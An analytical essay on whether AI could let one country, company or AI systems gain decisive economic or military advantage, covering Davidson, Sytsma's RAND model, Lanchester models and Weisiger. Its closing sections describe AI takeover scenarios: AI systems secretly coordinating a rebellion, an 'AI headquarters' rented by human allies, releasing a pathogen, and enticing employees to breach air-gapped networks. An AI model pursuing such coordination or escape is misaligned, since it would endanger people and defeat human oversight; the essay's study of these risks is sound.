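Twenty years earlier, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles on their way. He judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. His slow human judgement was the safeguard, because an automatic system might have passed the warning on as genuine, and Soviet leaders would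 have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

The danger grows when both sides automate, because their machines can react to each other. In 14 seconds of the Flash Crash, high-speed trading programs bought and sold more than 27,000 index contracts, largely among themselves, and their total holdings rose by only about 200. The exchange could halt trading for everyone, but no authority could do the same for two countries whose automated defences were attacking each other's networks. Each country might also fear that the other would strike during a halt.

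It therefore matters a great deal which decisions people delegate. A machine can disconnect a server or stop a training run in seconds and a person can review the decision the next morning, because these actions are usually easy to reverse, but a counterattack may be impossible to reverse. Participants in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted a way to strike at the rogue agents, and at least some in every run thought the country would need AI to defend itself against AI. If the same system could both detect an attack and launch the counterattack, a false alarm like Petrov's could start a war before anyone had time to doubt it.

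## From faster growth to economic dominance

A country could also pull far ahead without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the others for long enough. Each step would look like ordinary business, so institutions that respond to emergencies would have nothing obvious to respond to. Whether the lead became overwhelming would depend on the kind of growth.

### Steady leads and widening leads

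If two countries both double their output every year, one that is two years ahead will keep producing four times as much as the other. Under this kind of growth, a country increases its share of output only while it grows faster than its rivals, for instance because it automated first. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If its output doubled every year while other countries' output stayed constant, it would pass half of world output after 19 months but take more than eight years to reach 99 per cent.

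A lead widens if the doubling time itself keeps shrinking as an economy gets larger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson illustrates such faster-than-exponential growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. At any moment the economy grows at a yearly rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they begin by growing at 2 and 1 per cent a year:

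| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy an infinite output, so it can only describe growth before something runs short. The smaller economy follows the same curve, always 50 years behind. The ratio of their outputs rises because growth speeds up, so 50 years of growth multiplies output by a larger and larger factor.

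Davidson gives a more realistic example. If one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's, it is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once both economies double every two years, that lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate because full automation would let countries turn output into more labour, though he notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. Binder's automated economy, which uses no new technology, doubles about once a year whatever its size. A lead would not widen at that steady pace. Davidson's argument therefore depends on doubling times continuing to fall, which is one of the least certain parts of the industrial explosion.

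### Four objections to outgrowing the world

Davidson calls his article speculative and tests the idea against four objections. The equation treats each country as if it grew only from its own resources, but countries that trade with one another grow more like one large economy. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. He concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

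He thinks the leader in AI might reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of the total. The comparison is more an illustration than evidence, because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended far below half of world output.

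Davidson also says the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone stayed out.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a break in trade would be costly. He imagines every country's output falling to a third of its previous level. A leader that had produced more than half of the total would still be ahead, and at the growth rates he expects, it might soon recover. It could also reduce its trade with the others gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

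But the damage might not be equal. Suppose a leader produces 60 per cent of world output and everyone else produces 40. If the leader's output falls to a third and everyone else's falls only to half, each side produces 20 per cent of the original total, and the leader loses its majority. The result depends on which side controls the parts and skills that are hardest to replace.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. A leader has to discover each new technology, but others can copy it. In the twentieth century Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting methods that already existed. DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on American training techniques, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the output of an AI they pay to use, or take a robot apart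 to learn how it works.

American companies would have strong reasons to sell AI abroad, because AI is most valuable in combination with factories and manual workers, and most of those are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in existing German factories. Each sale would enrich an American company but also leave skills and robots in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban many such sales, accept a smaller economy in the short term and risk losing customers to Chinese companies.

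The last objection is that the winners might turn on one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later cut off the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The reply about governments is stronger, but it applies only to a single country, which is less likely than a bloc to have half of world output.

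Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would also need more than half of world output and a willingness to accept short-term losses. He suggests this might happen if a small group seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI to control its trade, or if the United States and its allies extended their limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would prevent one side from reaching 90 per cent of world output.

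Even a 90 per cent share of world output might not last, because the leader's growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's energy and materials first. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

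A single company would find it even harder. In Davidson's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, as Davidson expects just after AGI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI systems have first improved themselves a great deal.

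### Copying at human speed

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help. He replied that even if the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as today, spies and engineers elsewhere would still work at human speed.

Suppose a leader releases a new generation of robots every five years and a rival takes two years to copy each one. The rival is never more than one generation behind. If the leader then becomes a hundred times faster and the rival still takes two years to copy each one, the leader releases a new generation every 18 days, and each copy is 40 generations out of date by the time it is ready.

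Davidson answered that the rival would have AI too. Copying starts from a working example, so AI should speed it up at least as much as it speeds up invention. If copying also became 100 times faster, it would take about a week. But Kokotajlo assumed that the leader would keep its best systems to itself and everyone else's would be months behind. If those weaker systems made copying 20 times faster, each copy would take about five weeks and be two generations out of date.

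Davidson conceded that a six-month lag might be too long for followers to overcome during a very fast intelligence explosion. But he expects software progress to slow eventually, which would give followers time to catch up if industry still had years of expansion ahead. Kokotajlo expects software and industrial growth to overlap, so the leader would already own most of the important machinery by then.

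Kokotajlo's reply works best for software and designs. A manufacturer that needs six months to refit a factory can't bring out a new generation every 18 days, so followers would have longer to copy physical products. Established companies could also bargain. Davidson pointed out that ASML could turn down the leader's offer and wait six months for a rival with similar AI.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo thinks a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough for a decisive strategic advantage during and after the industrial revolution, though not for much of earlier history. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. This fits Davidson's equation, in which the delay between two economies stays the same while its effect grows. But Kokotajlo also came to believe that his original 2019 post, which he was reviewing,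 contained a serious mistake, and that a decisive advantage becomes less likely as more projects share in the progress.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma built a mathematical model for RAND to find out when an economic lead would widen even though rivals invest and imitate. He calls this a "decisive economic advantage", in which the leader's gains keep enlarging its lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance without a large outside shock. The term refers to income and does not imply that the leader can force others to obey.

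The model has two sides, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. It measures the gaps between the two sides in technology (Δx, how productive each side's AI is), deployment (Δz, how widely each economy uses AI) and hardware (Δh, how much capacity each side has to run AI). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the sides are equal, and doubling a gap squares the ratio, for example from 1.5 to 2.25.

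Once any initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps change each year by

change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

The symbols λx and λz describe how each gap changes on its own. They are negative if followers catch up by copying and adopting technology. The feedback β represents learning from use, because the side that runs more AI learns more about how to improve it. The feedback ρ represents the extra deployment that better technology makes possible.

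Even if both λs are negative, the gaps widen when

βρ > λxλz.

Suppose λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.20, so that on their own the technology gap would close by about 15 per cent a year and the deployment gap by about 20 per cent. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the gaps grow instead, because βρ is 0.04 and λxλz is only 0.03. A technology gap of 1 adds 0.2 a year to the deployment gap, which also loses a fifth of its size each year and so tends towards 1. A deployment gap of 1 then adds 0.2 a year to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.15.

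Such growth can be very slow, so a lead that only just meets the condition is far from dominance. In this example the gaps eventually grow by about 2.7 per cent a year, doubling about every 26 years. If investment adjusts quickly, a leader 1.5 times as rich as the follower would be 2.25 times as rich after those 26 years. If β and ρ were both 0.15, the gaps would instead shrink, eventually halving about every 30 years.

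Sytsma calls this loop the "development flywheel". He also describes a "hardware moat", which can form when a shortage of computers limits deployment. The leader spends some of its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from the experience and earns still more. If investment adjusts quickly to differences in productivity, the gap widens when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

where λh describes what the hardware gap does by itself and μ measures how strongly a lead in income raises the leader's hardware investment. With λx at −0.15, λh at −0.20 and β at 0.3, the lead fades if μ is 0.05 but grows if μ is 0.10. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the richer side, because it can afford to build more.

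Neither route requires AI that improves itself. Self-improvement corresponds to a positive λx, meaning that a technology gap grows even if deployment contributes nothing.

In a later article about the model, Sytsma uses the hardware moat to question the lesson many people drew from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 appeared to match leading American models despite export controls. This narrowed the technology gap but did not close the gaps in deployment and hardware. The same reasoning could favour China, which has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale, so it might gain an economic lead without having the best models.

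### How the assumptions shape the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most of the values at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and counted how often its income reached 100 times the follower's. A leader that starts equal to the follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years.

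| Head start | Reached a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Reached a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In about a fifth of all runs, the model's conditions made the lead fade. In the remaining runs, they favoured a widening lead but did not produce a hundredfold gap within 20 years, and the leader ended up only about 30 per cent richer on average.

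Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. The hardware moat produced another 80, and the development flywheel by itself produced only two, because a growing lead in deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware. Sytsma counts every run with a positive λx as an intelligence explosion, however small the value, so deployment and investment may have contributed more to some of the 1,942 than this classification implies.

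The overall percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62.5 per cent of the runs assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. About 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the roughly 1,500 others. On the same figures, someone who thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that a technology lead is self-reinforcing would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13 per cent of cases.

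The upper limit of 0.50 is uncertain. Sytsma derives it from estimates of how much AI could speed up software research, assuming that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation. If only an eighth survived, the limit would be about 0.26.

The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma found no historical precedent for either, so he let both vary from 0 to 1 to avoid ruling out important possibilities. Followers' catch-up rates are much smaller, because he based them on evidence such as the spread of smartphones. When λx is negative, the product λxλz averages about 0.034 and cannot exceed 0.108, while βρ averages 0.25. As long as hardware is plentiful, βρ exceeds 0.034 in about 85 per cent of draws. If β and ρ varied only from 0 to 0.3, that share would fall to about a quarter.

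Hardware shortages offset much of this tilt. Among the runs with a negative λx, the lead faded in more than half, and very few reached a hundredfold gap. High values of β and ρ may matter more in the other runs, where they speed up the growth of a technology lead that is already self-reinforcing.

The leader's initial advantage can also be very large. At the top of Sytsma's range, a two-year head start gives the leader a roughly sevenfold advantage in technology and another in deployment. If investment is fast and hardware is plentiful, the two multiply to create an income gap of more than fiftyfold before any feedback begins.

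The equations also let a widening gap grow forever. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size. He rightly presents the results as a study of mechanisms rather than a forecast. They are good evidence that a lead could widen without self-improving AI if the feedbacks were strong enough, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

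### Acting while the gap is small

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting when the leader's income first reached five times its own. One policy, which he calls "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and investment in hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, so that the leader deploys less and learns less. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years:

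| Policy | Strength | Technology lead feeds itself | Technology lead does not feed itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs. Denial does badly against a self-feeding lead because it barely changes λx, which causes the lead. The medium version lowers λx by 0.04, for example from 0.25 to 0.21, and the technology gap still feeds itself. Denial works better against the hardware moat because it weakens several links in the loop at once.

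There was also more time to respond in those cases. Sytsma reports that the gap took a median of about 14.5 years to reach a hundredfold, compared with about 10 years when the technology lead was self-reinforcing. Some self-reinforcing leads reached that gap in only three years.

Denial worked better when it began earlier. When the technology lead was self-reinforcing, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it began early, and about half as many if it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that early, weak measures work better than late, strong ones. The results support this less clearly when the lead was not self-reinforcing. In those runs, strong denial worked almost equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it prevented three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial.

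The test also assumes that the follower can carry out these policies at no cost. A country with a fifth of the leader's income may control nothing the leader needs. If it does control a scarce part of the chip supply chain, acting early means giving up sales while there is still reasonable doubt that the leader's advantage will last.

Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, so his model excludes misuse and loss of control. If the leading country lost control of its AI, the same feedbacks could expand an economy that its government no longer directed. Deploying AI faster, the follower's usual remedy, narrows the gap in the model, but in reality it could increase the risk that the follower loses control too.

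## From economic and technical superiority to military control

A country with a hundred times its rival's income may still be unable to make the rival obey. To gain control by force, it has to turn its output into weapons, replace the ones it loses, and either destroy its opponents or make them give up. Replacing lost weapons quickly is supposed to be one of the machines' great strengths in such a fight, and a simple model of combat shows how much it could help.

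### Attrition with replacement

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every fighter can aim at the enemy. Suppose M machines face H human opponents. Each opponent destroys h machines a day, and each machine disables m opponents a day. The two forces then change each day by

dM/dt = −hH

dH/dt = −mM

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that mM² − hH² stays constant throughout such a battle. This result, known as Lanchester's square law, means that a side's fighting strength depends on the square of its numbers, so doubling a force is worth as much as making each fighter four times as effective.

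If 1,000 machines fight 3,000 equally effective opponents, with h and m both equal to 0.01, the machines lose 30 and disable 10 opponents on the first day. After 35 days, no machines are left and 2,828 opponents are still fighting. The machines would win only if each were more than nine times as effective as an opponent.

Now suppose a factory sends p new machines a day to the battle:

dM/dt = p − hH

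A supply of 20 a day cancels the fire of 2,000 opponents, because 2,000 × 0.01 = 20. The machines are in effect fighting the other 1,000, which is an even match. With more than 20 a day they win, although their numbers fall at first unless the factory sends at least 30. In general, the machines win if

p > hH₀ − M₀√(hm),

where M₀ and H₀ are the starting numbers.

| New machines a day | Lowest number of machines | Result |
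|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Machines lose after 35 days; 2,828 opponents left |
| 19 | 0 | Machines lose after 152 days; 2,358 opponents left |
| 21 | 436 | Machines win after 375 days; 2,145 machines left |
| 25 | 866 | Machines win after 233 days; 2,646 machines left |
| 30 | 1,000 | Machines win after 182 days; 3,162 machines left |

A small difference in supply can thus reverse the outcome. But 20 machines a day is a lot for a force of 1,000, since a force that doubled every year would gain only about two a day at first. The factories would therefore have to be large compared with the force itself. Doubling the machines' effectiveness lowers the requirement from 20 a day to about 16, and making them twice as hard to destroy lowers it to about 8.

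The opponents can also attack the factory. If it makes 25 machines a day, the machines remain outnumbered until day 161, when each side has 1,400. The opponents win if they stop the factory before then. They can also replace their own losses, in which case the machines' supply has to exceed theirs by more than 20 a day.

Speed could also help the machines defeat a larger force one part at a time. MacKay shows that dividing a force into N equal parts, which the enemy then fights one after another, divides the force's fighting strength by N. If the 1,000 machines fought their 3,000 opponents in ten successive groups of 300, they would win without replacements and have 316 machines left. A faster side has a better chance of doing this because it can defeat one group before the next arrives.

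### The model and real battles

Real battles do not follow these equations closely. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) notes that researchers had published more than 700 theoretical developments of the model over 90 years without validating it for complex land battles.

Some of the best data come from the tank battle at Kursk in 1943 and the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) tests the square law and two alternatives on daily records of both. None of the three fitted well, and none did consistently better than the others. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejects the square law. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law's predictions for Kursk and Iwo Jima were often worse than assuming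 the average.

At Kursk, the square law even got the direction of the effect wrong. Under the law, a side with relatively more soldiers should suffer relatively fewer losses, but Pincombe and colleagues found that the ratio of Soviet to German losses rose with the ratio of Soviet to German troops. They also found that the amount of German small-arms fire was unrelated to the number of German soldiers present for most of the battle. The number of fighters is evidently a poor measure of how hard they are fighting on a particular day.

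MacKay thinks a poor fit is to be expected, because battles that produce good records tend to be a series of small engagements. He values the model for making people think about the conditions of a fight. The threshold of 20 machines a day is useful only in that sense. Whether or not the square law holds, any force shrinks if it loses units faster than it receives them.

### Production in the Second World War

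The Second World War best supports the case for production. The economic historian Mark Harrison divides it into two periods in *The economics of World War II* (1998). Until about the end of 1941, Germany and Japan inflicted overwhelming defeats on richer opponents through surprise, speed and skill. From 1942 it became a war of attrition, in which the Allies could recover from mistakes and replace their losses. The combined output of the main Allied economies was twice that of the Axis in 1941 and 3.3 times in 1944. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies made at least two and a half times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and about five times as many tanks. In *The USSR and Total War* (2005), Harrison concludes that economic factors mattered more to the Allied victory than military or political ones.

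In Harrison's first period of the war, countries with about half their enemies' output came close to winning because they moved quickly. He attributes their failure to finish the war largely to military setbacks. Production decided the outcome only because the Allies survived long enough to use it. The Soviet economy was about as large as Germany's before the war and much smaller by 1942, after the invasion, yet the Soviet Union kept fighting.

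The historian Phillips O'Brien gives less weight to the great land battles. The University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII* (2015) summarises his finding that the Allies destroyed over half of the Axis's equipment before it reached the battlefield. By 1944 the Axis was losing a quarter of its new aircraft on their first deployment flights because of poor pilot training, fuel shortages and bad workmanship. The German tanks lost at Kursk and El Alamein together were worth about 0.3 per cent of a year's German armament output. The battles look small in this comparison partly because it measures tank losses alone against the output of all weapons, and leaves out the soldiers.

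O'Brien's work redefines p in the combat model as the number of machines that reach the fight in working order. If half are lost on the way, a factory has to build 40 a day to deliver 20. Autonomous aircraft would avoid one of the Axis's problems, the need for trained pilots, but they would still need fuel or electricity, sound parts and a safe route to the front.

### Wars the stronger producer did not win

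In Vietnam the United States tried to win by attrition. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, wanted to reach a "crossover point" at which the communist side would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them, but he never reached a lasting one. About 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age each year. American analysts also concluded that communist forces started most of the fighting, so they could reduce their losses by fighting less. Most of their heavy weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, whose factories the United States was not willing to bomb.

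An opponent who hides also changes the mathematics. *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* (2022) describes a version of Lanchester's equations that S. J. Deitchman developed for guerrilla warfare in 1962. Guerrillas aim at soldiers they can see, while the soldiers fire into areas where guerrillas might be. With S soldiers and G guerrillas,

dS/dt = −aG

dG/dt = −bSG

where a and b measure how effective each side's fire is. The soldiers hit fewer guerrillas as fewer remain to be hit. Suppose there are 1,000 guerrillas, each disabling 0.01 soldiers a day, and each soldier is at first a tenth as effective. The army then needs about 4,500 soldiers to win. If its soldiers could see the guerrillas and were equally effective, slightly more than 1,000 would be enough. Better sensors are therefore one way in which AI could turn a long guerrilla war into a short one.

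Greater production did not give the United States lasting control of Afghanistan. The American economy was more than a thousand times as large as Afghanistan's. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001, but the Taliban outlasted the occupation and retook Kabul in August 2021.

In both wars, however, the United States used only part of its strength, worried about its own casualties, and wanted to leave behind a friendly government. The wars are good evidence that a stronger producer can fail to rule a country, but much weaker evidence that it cannot destroy one.

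### Weisiger on the limits of speed

The political scientist Alex Weisiger applies lessons like these to AI in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He takes no position on how soon AGI might arrive. He expects that a country with AGI would gain real military advantages, but smaller ones than people assume.

Weisiger first argues that cleverness has limits in war, because opponents learn to be unpredictable and no amount of reasoning can reliably beat a random choice. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to guard, even a perfect planner picks the unguarded road only half the time. The attacker would do better to find out where the defenders are, so sensors and spies may be worth more than a better plan. His own example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on a deception and could have ended with the German army cut off.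 An AGI might have found the best available plan, but even that plan would have been risky.

Weisiger sees several obstacles to gaining a military advantage through speed. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so defenders disperse, take cover and give up ground slowly. AI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Whatever gives one side an edge also becomes the other side's main target, as in Ukraine. Few systems would last long in battle against a comparable opponent, so an army that relied on AI would need constant replacements, and the supply would limit what it could do.

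These obstacles are physical, which makes them more convincing than a general claim that war is unpredictable. But the resupply obstacle depends on how fast today's factories can produce drones. If automated industry could replace drones much faster than an opponent could shoot them down, resupply would become a strength. Weisiger's argument is stronger against a small technical lead at the start of an industrial expansion than against a country that already has a far larger automated economy.

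Weisiger is also confident that an AI could not reliably reach systems with no connection to outside networks. But people regularly carry files into such systems, and in 2008 an infected memory stick let a malicious program into classified American military networks. An AI might be able to get a careless or disloyal employee to do the same. Weisiger's broader point is more secure, because damaging some networks would fall far short of leaving a whole country defenceless.

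Two of his limits are political. Nuclear weapons would deter attacks on the core interests of the states that have them, and even after a complete victory, the winner would have to govern people who did not want it there. AI-written propaganda might not help, since people who suspected a foreign machine behind every message might become more hostile.

Weisiger thinks some countries would be less safe than others. Iraq's army collapsed quickly against American forces in 2003, and he expects a growing gap between modern armies and those that do not use AI well. AI could also help defenders by making a well-supplied position even more dangerous to approach.

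### Whether a short lead could defeat nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner disagrees most sharply with Weisiger about nuclear weapons. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The leading side could then destroy a rival's armed forces without heavy casualties of its own.

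A disarming attack has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear missiles, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one before launch. On average one survives. If missile defences then stop nine out of ten of the survivors, and all these chances are independent, the probability that at least one missile gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

In practice, failures would often happen together, which would make the worst outcomes more severe. A single submarine that the attacker failed to find could carry dozens of warheads. Few governments would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing one or more cities unless they believed that waiting was even more dangerous.

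Aschenbrenner's interceptors would also take time to build. Assigning 2,000 to each of 500 missiles would require a million. Factories that started at 1,000 a year would have to double their output ten times to make a million a year, which would take ten years if output doubled annually and ten months if it doubled monthly. A lead of a few months is therefore enough only if industry grows far faster than most estimates suggest, or if the attack relies mainly on software. A cyberattack on the systems that control a rival's missiles could be much quicker, but the attacker could not test it fully in advance and would put its own cities at risk if it failed.

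*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability jumped extremely fast and left nuclear-armed rivals unable to credibly threaten retaliation. If capability improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. They could also see the advantage coming and intervene before it was complete.

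Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both conditions will hold has a strong reason not to race, though they do not claim that either will. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack data centres and chip factories while it still can. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs so much infrastructure, and if the race is close enough for rivals to think they could win, the leader might lose.

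The argument is more persuasive about rivals' incentives to strike first than about whether they would do so in time. To strike first, a government would have to notice the project, believe a forecast about technology that did not yet exist, and attack a nuclear power because of that forecast. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that doubted the forecast might well wait until it was too late. So the rivals' slowness, which makes a sudden lead more dangerous for them, could also make it safer for the leader to try to gain one.

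Katzke and Futerman also note that the risk of losing control of the AI is highest, at least in theory, during a sudden leap in capability. A state that met both conditions might therefore defeat its rivals' deterrents with a system it could not control.

### Machines that want no territory

Weisiger writes about states, and some of his objections are weaker if AI systems act for themselves. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening something an opponent values, such as a government's cities and citizens. An AI system might care only about keeping some copies of itself running, or about a goal it can achieve without surviving. If it expects people to shut it down anyway, a threat to destroy it gives it little reason to hold back.

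People would also have trouble choosing a target. The machines might be running in data centres near the defenders' cities, or in neutral countries. Nuclear weapons could still destroy chip factories and power stations, which might make an AI that depended on those facilities cautious. But people depend on the same power stations, so the threat would be more credible against a separate industrial region that only the machines used.

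Even machines that did not aim to govern anyone would face the difficulty of governing a defeated people until they could do without human workers, because they would have to keep the population working. Occupation has often been bad for production. Harrison finds that wherever the Axis powers conquered, incomes fell and resources became harder to extract. The output of occupied France fell every year, and Japan never managed to exploit occupied China systematically. Machines might supervise workers more closely than any occupying army, but the work they needed would also be much more complicated than growing food or digging coal.

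The physical limits apply to both kinds of attacker. Machines that act for themselves still lose equipment in battle, need replacements and face opponents who learn. They also start without the factories, army and public cooperation that a state has. But if they have no use for the land and no reason to protect the people living on it, they can release a pathogen instead of invading, an option most states would reject. Defences against invasion would then be useless, though Vermeer's team found that people who had isolated themselves could survive.

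Machines acting alone would therefore have the most trouble with a long war of conquest. An attack meant only to destroy avoids the problem of governing and part of the problem of deterrence, but only an AI that was self-sufficient, or did not mind being destroyed, could accept the consequences.

### One side or many

Counting all the world's AI systems as one army assumes that they would fight together. Karnofsky thinks divided ownership would not stop them if they were willing to coordinate, and in Cold Takes he compares this to a revolution. People who have lived quietly under a government can start fighting very quickly once they see that enough others will join them. AI systems might likewise behave well for years until they see that enough others would join, and a few isolated incidents would not stop companies from using them. He does not specify how the systems would coordinate, suggesting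 only that they could do something as simple as email one another.

AI systems can easily send each other messages. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left messages for one another, although they all belonged to one company. Systems from rival developers would also have to trust each other, which would be harder. An AI that receives a proposal to rebel cannot easily tell whether it comes from another AI or from a security team running a test, and it might gain more by reporting the plot than by joining it. If the rebellion succeeded, the strongest system might turn on its partners, just as countries in a bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might turn on each other. A weaker AI that foresaw this might prefer to stay on the side of humans.

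Whether the AI systems all fight on the same side could matter more than how many there are. Suppose 3,000 armed machines face 2,000 equally effective people. By Lanchester's square law, the machines win with 2,236 left if they all fight together. If 1,000 of them stay out, the two sides are evenly matched. If those 1,000 join the people, the people's side wins with 2,236 left.

Copies of a single model are more likely to act together than separately trained systems, because they have the same weights and probably much the same aims. If the industry were so concentrated that one model ran most of the world's robots and data centres, a flaw in its aims could affect nearly all of them at once. A government that used several unrelated models would be harder to surprise, provided that none of them depended on the others for its safety checks. But developers often train new models on the output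 of older ones, so systems with different owners may have more in common than they appear to.

Karnofsky also considers what the machines would do if people discovered what was happening. Most servers are in a limited number of places, so people could attack them or shut them down. He therefore expects the machines to look for an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies might rent it for them, so that it looked like an ordinary business. The machines could then build up enough weapons there to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. As the headquarters grew, people who no longer trusted their own AI systems would have to switch them off and lose the work those systems did.

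The last part of this answer is the strongest because it does not require every AI to join the rebellion. Doubt about which systems are loyal could be enough to weaken the defenders. The headquarters is less plausible as a base for a long war. It could hold many AI instances, but it would still need chips, spare parts and electricity from outside, so an embargo would work on it as it does on a small country. Karnofsky himself calls the scenario speculative.

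Rivalry between AI systems makes it less likely that any one of them ends up ruling the world, but it would not guarantee people's safety. If two governments gave their AI systems control of weapons because each feared the other's, the systems could keep serving opposite sides and still fight a war that neither government could stop, endangering the people living where they fought.
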